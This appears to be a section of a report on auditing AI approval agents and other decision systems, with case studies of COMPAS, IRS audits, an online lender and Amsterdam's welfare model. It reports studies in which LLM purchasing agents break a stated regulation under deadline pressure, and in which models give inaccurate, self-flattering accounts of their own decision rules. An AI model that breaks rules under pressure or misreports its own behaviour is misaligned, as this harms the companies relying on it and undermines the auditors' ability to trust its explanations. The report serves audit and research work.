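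Okamoto and colleagues tested how 12 models responded to pressure when acting as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000, and these suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers combined three wordings of the regulation with four levels of enforcement and ran each combination 25 times. In further tests, they added messages from managers, news about other companies, or pleas from the employee. The table shows how often four of the models chose a certified supplier.

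| Model | Regulation "requires" certified suppliers | Same wording, with a small and unlikely fine | Neutral statement that a regulation exists | Neutral statement, small fine and urgent deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 0% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 0% |

Mentioning a small fine made Gemini far less compliant, perhaps because the fine was cheaper than a certified supplier. A deadline had the most consistent effect. With a deadline, the neutral wording and a small fine, no model chose a certified supplier more than 9% of the time.

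That last result needs careful interpretation because the neutral wording, "The state has enacted an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1k", doesn't tell the agent to do anything, and some models had performed poorly even before the deadline appeared. Grok's rate with the neutral wording and a small fine was already 8%, so its fall to 0% is weak evidence about deadlines. GPT-OSS's fall from at least 84% to 9% is much stronger evidence.

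An approval agent could respond to deadlines in the same way. The auditor can test this by adding "needed today" to a request or removing it.

In 96% of the violations, the agent's answer mentioned the regulation it was breaking. A search for answers that cite a rule and then override it would therefore find most of the violations. The share of violations in which the answer never mentioned the rule ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models, and two of the more compliant models had the highest shares.

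### Can the agent state its own rule?

Asking the agent what rule it follows would take much less work. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found that models can sometimes answer such questions with moderate accuracy. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 fictional customers, such as Macbeth choosing between apartments. Each customer had random weights, from −100 to +100, for five features such as ceiling height. The training examples included the customers' choices but never the weights.

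Plunkett and colleagues then estimated the weights each model used from 50 new choices per customer, and asked the model in separate sessions to report its weights. The correlation between estimated and reported weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and the original models' reports had almost no correlation with those weights (0.10 and −0.01). After further training on correct reports for half the customers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

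A correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual ones. An auditor could use the reported weights for ideas about what to test, but the correlation is too low for them to replace the test.

Good decisions don't guarantee good reports either. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models and measured both abilities during training. At an early stage, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it used. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models chose nearly as well but never learned to report the weights they used accurately, and two of them tended to report the reverse of the truth.

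In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that even accurate reports don't show that a model observes its own decision process. The model may instead have stored a description of itself during training, a possibility that Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge. An auditor can use an accurate description whatever its source, but a stored one could become outdated if a later update changed the agent's decisions but not the description.

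Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models could predict behaviour that nobody had specially trained into them. They measured how often 12 models showed behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure or breaking a policy, and asked the models to predict their own rates in different situations. The average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models seemed to be describing AI assistants in general. They also made themselves look better by estimating their own rates 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's when a high rate was harmful.

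These results differ from Plunkett and colleagues' partly because that team asked about narrow preferences the models had just learned, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about general habits. An approval agent's unwritten limit could come from its general training, its prompt or its memory, so it is probably closer to a general habit. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because it found that for several traits, a model that agreed more strongly with a statement about its preferences tended to act on it less.

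An auditor might also ask the agent what change would reverse a particular decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a conflict between giving a change that would reverse the decision and giving the smallest such change. If the agent refers a $900 software request from Marketing and says it would have approved $50, the answer is correct but doesn't locate the cutoff. If it says it would have approved only $500 or less, it is repeating the written rule, and the auditor will miss the $800 limit it actually follows.

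An agent's explanation can sound reasonable and still leave out the fact that changed the decision. The auditor can treat the explanation as a hypothesis and check it against the log and a few replays. The auditor can also put the same question to a different model that has read only the written policy. If both give the same answer, the agent's explanation probably contains nothing beyond the policy.

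### Choosing a remedy

Once the auditor knows which fact changes the decision, the company has to decide whether the agent or the written rule is wrong. Marketing's managers may have allowed software up to $800 for years without writing it down. To find out, the auditor can ask several managers and the person responsible for the budget to decide a sample of these requests without seeing the agent's decisions. A log with no overrides is much weaker evidence that managers agree with the agent, because they may never have looked at the requests.

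If the budget holder accepts the exception, the company should write it into the rule, including its department, region and limit. The new rule applies only from its effective date, so earlier approvals remain over-approvals under the old one.

Any remedy needs testing because it can create a new problem. Priest tried rewriting every complaint into one plain style before the decision. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut the gap linked to education by 94% and the gap linked to social and economic status by 87%. For JEV, it reversed the gaps linked to age and education. The rewriting also did not clearly make either system's decisions on individual complaints more stable. After any change, the auditor should rerun the original pairs, together with a sample of ordinary requests.

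| Cause | Test that identifies it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | Reword the rule to state each possible reading, and replay the same requests. The decisions change with the wording. | Change the written rule. Choose one reading and state it as a direct instruction. |
| Unstated but accepted exception | Ask managers and the budget holder to decide the same requests without seeing the agent's decisions. They approve them too. | Change the written rule to include the exception. If the budget holder rejects it, enforce the existing limit with a fixed workflow condition. |
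| Unit error | Submit the same value in two currencies, such as €480 and $528. The decisions differ. | Convert amounts in ordinary code before the agent sees them. |
| Precedent | Replay the request alone and with its original session or retrieved cases. The decisions differ. | Start a new session for each request, and remove mistaken cases from the agent's memory. |
| Irrelevant attribute | Replay pairs that differ only in that attribute, with repeated runs of each version. The approval rates differ. | Remove the attribute from what the agent sees. If it is part of the writing style, try a standard rewrite and test for new gaps. |

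## What have audits of deployed decision systems recovered?

Researchers and journalists have recovered parts of the rules behind a US criminal-risk score, the selection of US tax returns for audit, an online lender's prices and a Dutch city's check on welfare applications. All four systems rely on scoring models, which turn a fixed list of facts about a person into a number. None is a language-model agent that reads a written policy, so these audits are better evidence about audit methods than about how approval agents behave.

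### The lower edge of a criminal-risk score

Courts across the US use COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, collects 137 variables through a questionnaire and combines them into subscales such as history of violence. It then adds up the subscales with weights that it keeps secret. According to its documentation, the raw score for violent crime is

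−*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × violence + *w*₄ × education and work + *w*₅ × noncompliance.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested whether the score falls in a straight line with age. They had scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida, but none of the answers to 22 questions about education, work and drug use. In an ordinary regression, the estimated effect of age could therefore include effects of the missing answers.

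Rudin and colleagues avoided this by looking only at the lowest score at each age. In the documented formula, only age and age at first arrest can lower the score. The lowest score at age 30 should therefore belong to someone first arrested at 30 who has the minimum on every subscale, and that person's score depends only on age. If the formula is right, the lowest score falls linearly with age, with slope −(*w*₁ + *w*₂).

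The lower edge they found fell more slowly at older ages. For the general score, it fell by 0.056 points per year up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. For the violence score, it fell by 0.205 points per year up to about 22 and by only 0.025 after 48, so a year of age counted about eight times as much for the youngest defendants as for the oldest. COMPAS is a fixed program that adds no random noise, so a few people at the edge can reveal a lot about its rule. An approval agent that answers partly at random would blur such an edge.

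For most ages, the method needs at least one person with the minimum score on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check this fully for one subscale and approximately for two others, but not for education and work or for drug use. They fitted each of the two curves to about 100 people, and only Northpointe could confirm the result.

The news organisation ProPublica had earlier accused COMPAS of racial bias, partly because, in its regression, Black defendants got higher scores than others of the same age, sex and criminal history. The regression used a straight line for age and so missed the bend. Because age is correlated with race in the Broward data, this may have distorted the estimate for race, as in the mortgage regressions described earlier. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores and predicted what was left, adding race to a linear model reduced the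 typical error only from 0.572 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

This conclusion is less secure than the bend, because even a real difference between groups may improve predictions very little. If two equally large groups differed by 0.2 points with everything else equal, adding race would reduce an error of 0.572 only to about 0.563. A young defendant's general score takes three and a half years to fall by 0.2 points. Criminal history also explained little of the variation in scores that remained after accounting for age, so COMPAS may rely heavily on the missing questionnaire answers. One of those questions is about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, and race could affect the score through answers like that.

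ProPublica's other evidence was that COMPAS made different kinds of errors for Black and White defendants. Rudin and colleagues reply that a model using only age would look just as unfair by that measure. Northpointe disputed each of ProPublica's claims of bias, relying on its own definition of fairness. Rudin and colleagues say the rebuttal didn't address why courts should use a secret formula at all.

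The reconstruction also turned up scores that look like mistakes. Some people with long or violent records had the lowest possible score, even though a record can only raise the score under the documented formula. Rudin and colleagues suspect that someone entered the data incorrectly or left some out, but they couldn't prove it. Similarly, a prisoner who was denied parole after an error on his form couldn't show that the error had changed his score.

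### Tax audits and the choice of target

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although the IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race. The researchers used about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. Outsiders had long been unable to study the question because tax returns are private. The researchers got access after President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess their programmes for racial equity, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*.

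To estimate race, Elzayn and colleagues used three clues: first name, surname and neighbourhood. Public data show how common each is among Black people and among everyone else. The method starts with the share of the population that is Black and multiplies the odds by a ratio for each clue. Suppose 12% of people are Black, and a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood four times. The odds are then

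(0.12/0.88) × 3 × 2 × 4 ≈ 3.3,

which is a probability of about 77%. The multiplication assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true. Elzayn and colleagues got similar results when they used only the neighbourhood.

A probability of 77% doesn't say whether this particular taxpayer is Black, so they calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. Let *bᵢ* be the estimated probability for return *i*, and let *Yᵢ* be 1 if the IRS audited it and 0 if not. The first estimate counts each return partly in both groups:

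Σ *bᵢYᵢ* / Σ *bᵢ* − Σ (1 − *bᵢ*)*Yᵢ* / Σ (1 − *bᵢ*).

The first estimate is too low if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits those who are Black more often. The second estimate, the slope of a line fitted to *Y* against *b*, is too high if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. This could happen, for instance, because names and neighbourhoods also reflect income.

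If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues checked the conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina, whose voter records include self-reported race, and found that both held. The estimates were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, in a population where the IRS audited about 0.5% of returns. A company could use the same method to compare its agent's approval rates across a trait missing from its log, if it knew the trait for a sample of staff.

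Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and the IRS audits claimants more than other taxpayers. But even among claimants, the IRS audited about 3.0% of Black taxpayers and 1.0% of others. It also audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

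To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know which returns contained errors, including returns the IRS would normally never check. They used nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had assigned at random for research. They then selected 1.45% of the EITC claims in this sample, matching the real audit rate, using a different target each time.

| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
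|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total of unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total of unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Selecting returns for wrongly claimed credits reproduces most of the gap, and selecting them for all unpaid tax reverses it, because different mistakes are common in different groups. About 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others had wrongly claimed a child or other dependant, which leads to large overclaims of credits. But the largest sums of unpaid tax came mostly from business owners who had reported too little income, and these owners were disproportionately not Black. Underreporting averaged $22,578 on returns selected by actual unpaid tax, compared with $9,595 on those selected by actual overclaims. Audits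 of business income also cost more, however.

The IRS keeps its selection method confidential. Some of the researchers saw details but couldn't publish them, so the simulated results in the table are the main public evidence. The simulated results closely match the actual audit rates, and government documents describe the main selection programme as a search for people who don't qualify for credits. Elzayn and colleagues also suspect that the prediction model's design adds to the gap, but their evidence is only suggestive.

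In a letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) accepted the general findings and named the large number of EITC audits as a major cause of the gap. Fewer EITC audits would shrink the gap in percentage points, but that wouldn't by itself change the threefold ratio among claimants. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (TIGTA, 2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, gives another IRS explanation. Government records often lack fathers' Social Security numbers, especially for Black and Hispanic fathers, which makes it harder to confirm that their children qualify.

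Officials also disagree about the right target. Treasury's Audit Disparities Subcommittee (2024) noted that reports of improper EITC payments had led Congress and federal watchdogs, including the inspector general, to push for more audits of claimants. TIGTA reported that by May 2025 the IRS had introduced a new scoring model and was planning or running trials of two others, but had no results yet and no measurable goal for reducing the disparity.

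### Why approval and default rates can mislead about a lender

Loans have an advantage for an auditor, because later repayments show how risky each borrower was. But simple comparisons of those outcomes can be as misleading as raw approval rates. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply to a lender that knows each applicant's exact risk of default and approves anyone below 10%.

| Risk of default | Group A | Group B | Decision |
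|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 20 | Approve |
| 9% | 20 | 40 | Approve |
| 15% | 20 | 40 | Refuse |

The lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, which makes it look harsher on B. Among approved borrowers, the expected default rate is (60 × 2% + 20 × 9%)/80, or about 3.8%, in group A and 6.7% in group B, which makes the lender look more lenient towards B. Both conclusions are wrong because the lender applies the same 10% limit on default risk to everyone. This problem is called **inframarginality**. A group's rates depend on the risks of all its members, including those far from the limit, while the limit determines only who is approved.

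The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing profits instead. If a lender sets each interest rate to match the borrower's risk, safe and risky loans should earn the same on average. For a one-year loan with interest rate *r* and default probability *q*, where a borrower who defaults repays nothing,

expected return = (1 − *q*)(1 + *r*) − 1.

To earn 8%, the lender must charge 10.2% when the risk is 2% and 18.7% when it is 9%. A group's average return then doesn't depend on its mix of risks. But if the lender believes a group's risk is 9% and it is really 10%, it charges 18.7% and earns only 6.8%. A lower return therefore suggests that the lender has charged that group too little for its risk.

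*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 79,251 personal loans that a US online lender made in 2019. Software approved and priced the loans without human involvement. The lender supplied every variable its risk model used, along with repayment data. The lender had estimated race from names and addresses, much as in the tax study, and gender from first names.

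Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers and men therefore seem to have paid too little interest relative to their risk, and women too much. This differs from the higher denial rates for Black applicants in the mortgage studies described earlier, but those studies measured approvals, not prices.

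Caution about risk would not explain the gaps in returns. The lender did demand higher returns on risky loans, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups and had some of its highest profit targets, so caution should have raised the returns on their loans. The gaps also do not appear to arise because Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and turning down expensive offers. Coots and colleagues found similar gaps when they estimated the returns if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer.

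The most likely cause is **miscalibration**, meaning that the predicted risks don't match how often people default. The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same variables, without race or gender. This model underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them among women. They also checked the lender's interest rates, which should rise with its risk scores. Among borrowers charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men, so the lender's own model is probably miscalibrated in the same way.

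Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected the miscalibration. Under that model, approvals would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women, and the average interest rate for Black borrowers would rise by 0.8 points. US law forbids lenders to use race or gender this way. The study leaves open whether fairness should mean ignoring race and gender or charging equally risky people the same price.

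The test can't show whether the lender approved the right people. If a lender refused some minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly, the returns would look normal. The test also requires years of repayment data and a reliable guess at each borrower's group, and errors in those guesses may hide part of a gap in returns between groups.

An expense agent doesn't set prices, so an auditor can't compare returns. A company could record another outcome, such as whether staff still used a software licence three months after the agent approved it. But comparing the averages for Marketing and Sales would run into the problem of inframarginality again, since one department may request more things that everyone needs. The auditor would have to compare requests near the agent's cutoff, and there may be few of those.

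### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam spent several years building Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. It scored applicants on 15 facts, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also chose a type of model that lets people see how it arrives at a score.

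Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* examined Amsterdam's welfare model after a public records request. As Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes, the city gave them several versions of the model, which they used to score an invented applicant. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing real applications, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned counts of right and wrong flags for each group.

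Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

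The first three measures suggest that the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests the opposite. The measures are linked:

wrongly flagged out of all = flagged out of all × wrongly flagged out of those flagged,

wrongly flagged out of all = share needing no investigation × wrongly flagged out of that share.

According to the city's labels, 53% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 40% of the others needed no investigation. Because those shares differ, a model that wrongly flags anyone can't make all four measures equal across the two groups. The labels are also open to doubt, because the city admitted that deciding who needed an investigation was partly subjective.

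The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would face the same rate of needless investigations. By that measure, the first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city had trained the model on past investigations. To correct the difference, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigation and more weight to those who hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, this removed almost all of the difference.

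The city then used the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than the city intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed attention. In November 2023, the city announced it was ending the trial.

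Lighthouse Reports can partly explain the poor performance. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. The reversal is harder to explain, though part of it may be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 18% of men and 22% of women, the difference would be only about two standard errors.

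The city's reweighting of the data by nationality also had the side effect of widening another gap. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly targeted, and the difference grew after the correction. The city said it hadn't checked for bias by parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall wouldn't guarantee equal treatment of migrant women. The journalists couldn't test whether migrant women were treated equally because the city's counts covered one trait at a time. A fault affecting one combination of traits could have gone unnoticed, as with the invented agent's Marketing exception.

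The people involved still disagree about whether the city was right to stop Smart Check. De Zwart thinks the city should never judge people by patterns in others' past behaviour. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis.

### What each level of access allowed

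The four audits recovered different things largely because the auditors had different access.

| System | What the auditors had | What they recovered | What stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Scores and some of the inputs | How the score falls with age | The other weights and the missing answers |
| US tax audits | Decisions, nearly all inputs and random audits | The target that produces most of the gap | Permission to publish the selection method |
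| Online lender | Decisions, all inputs and repayments | Unequal returns and their likely cause | The lender's own risk scores |
| Smart Check | The model, and error counts by group | How it scores a person, and whom it wrongly flags | Individual applications and combinations of traits |

Rudin and colleagues had scores but only some of the inputs, so they had to rely on assumptions about people at the edge of the data. Coots and colleagues had all the inputs, so they could build a substitute for a model they never saw. Because the substitute could still differ from the original, they also checked it against the lender's actual interest rates.

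Auditors who have the model can change one fact and see the new score, as in a replay. But the model alone doesn't show how often the scores are wrong for real people. To measure that, the journalists in Amsterdam needed the results of investigations, and they had to trust the city's counts. When the city reran some of its analysis, it couldn't fully reproduce its earlier figures.

Rotterdam, which also scored welfare recipients, shows that access can depend on luck. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *Wired* used freedom of information laws to obtain the city's code, training data and model, according to the project page *Rotterdam Risk Score*. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that officials had sent some of the key information by accident. The reporters found that the model was biased against women, parents and people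 who weren't native Dutch speakers. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code designed to test for such bias.

A company that audits its own approval agent can have better access than any of these outsiders, because it can combine a complete log with replays. Seeing the model's weights would help the company less than access to Smart Check helped the journalists, because the city had chosen a type of model that people could read.
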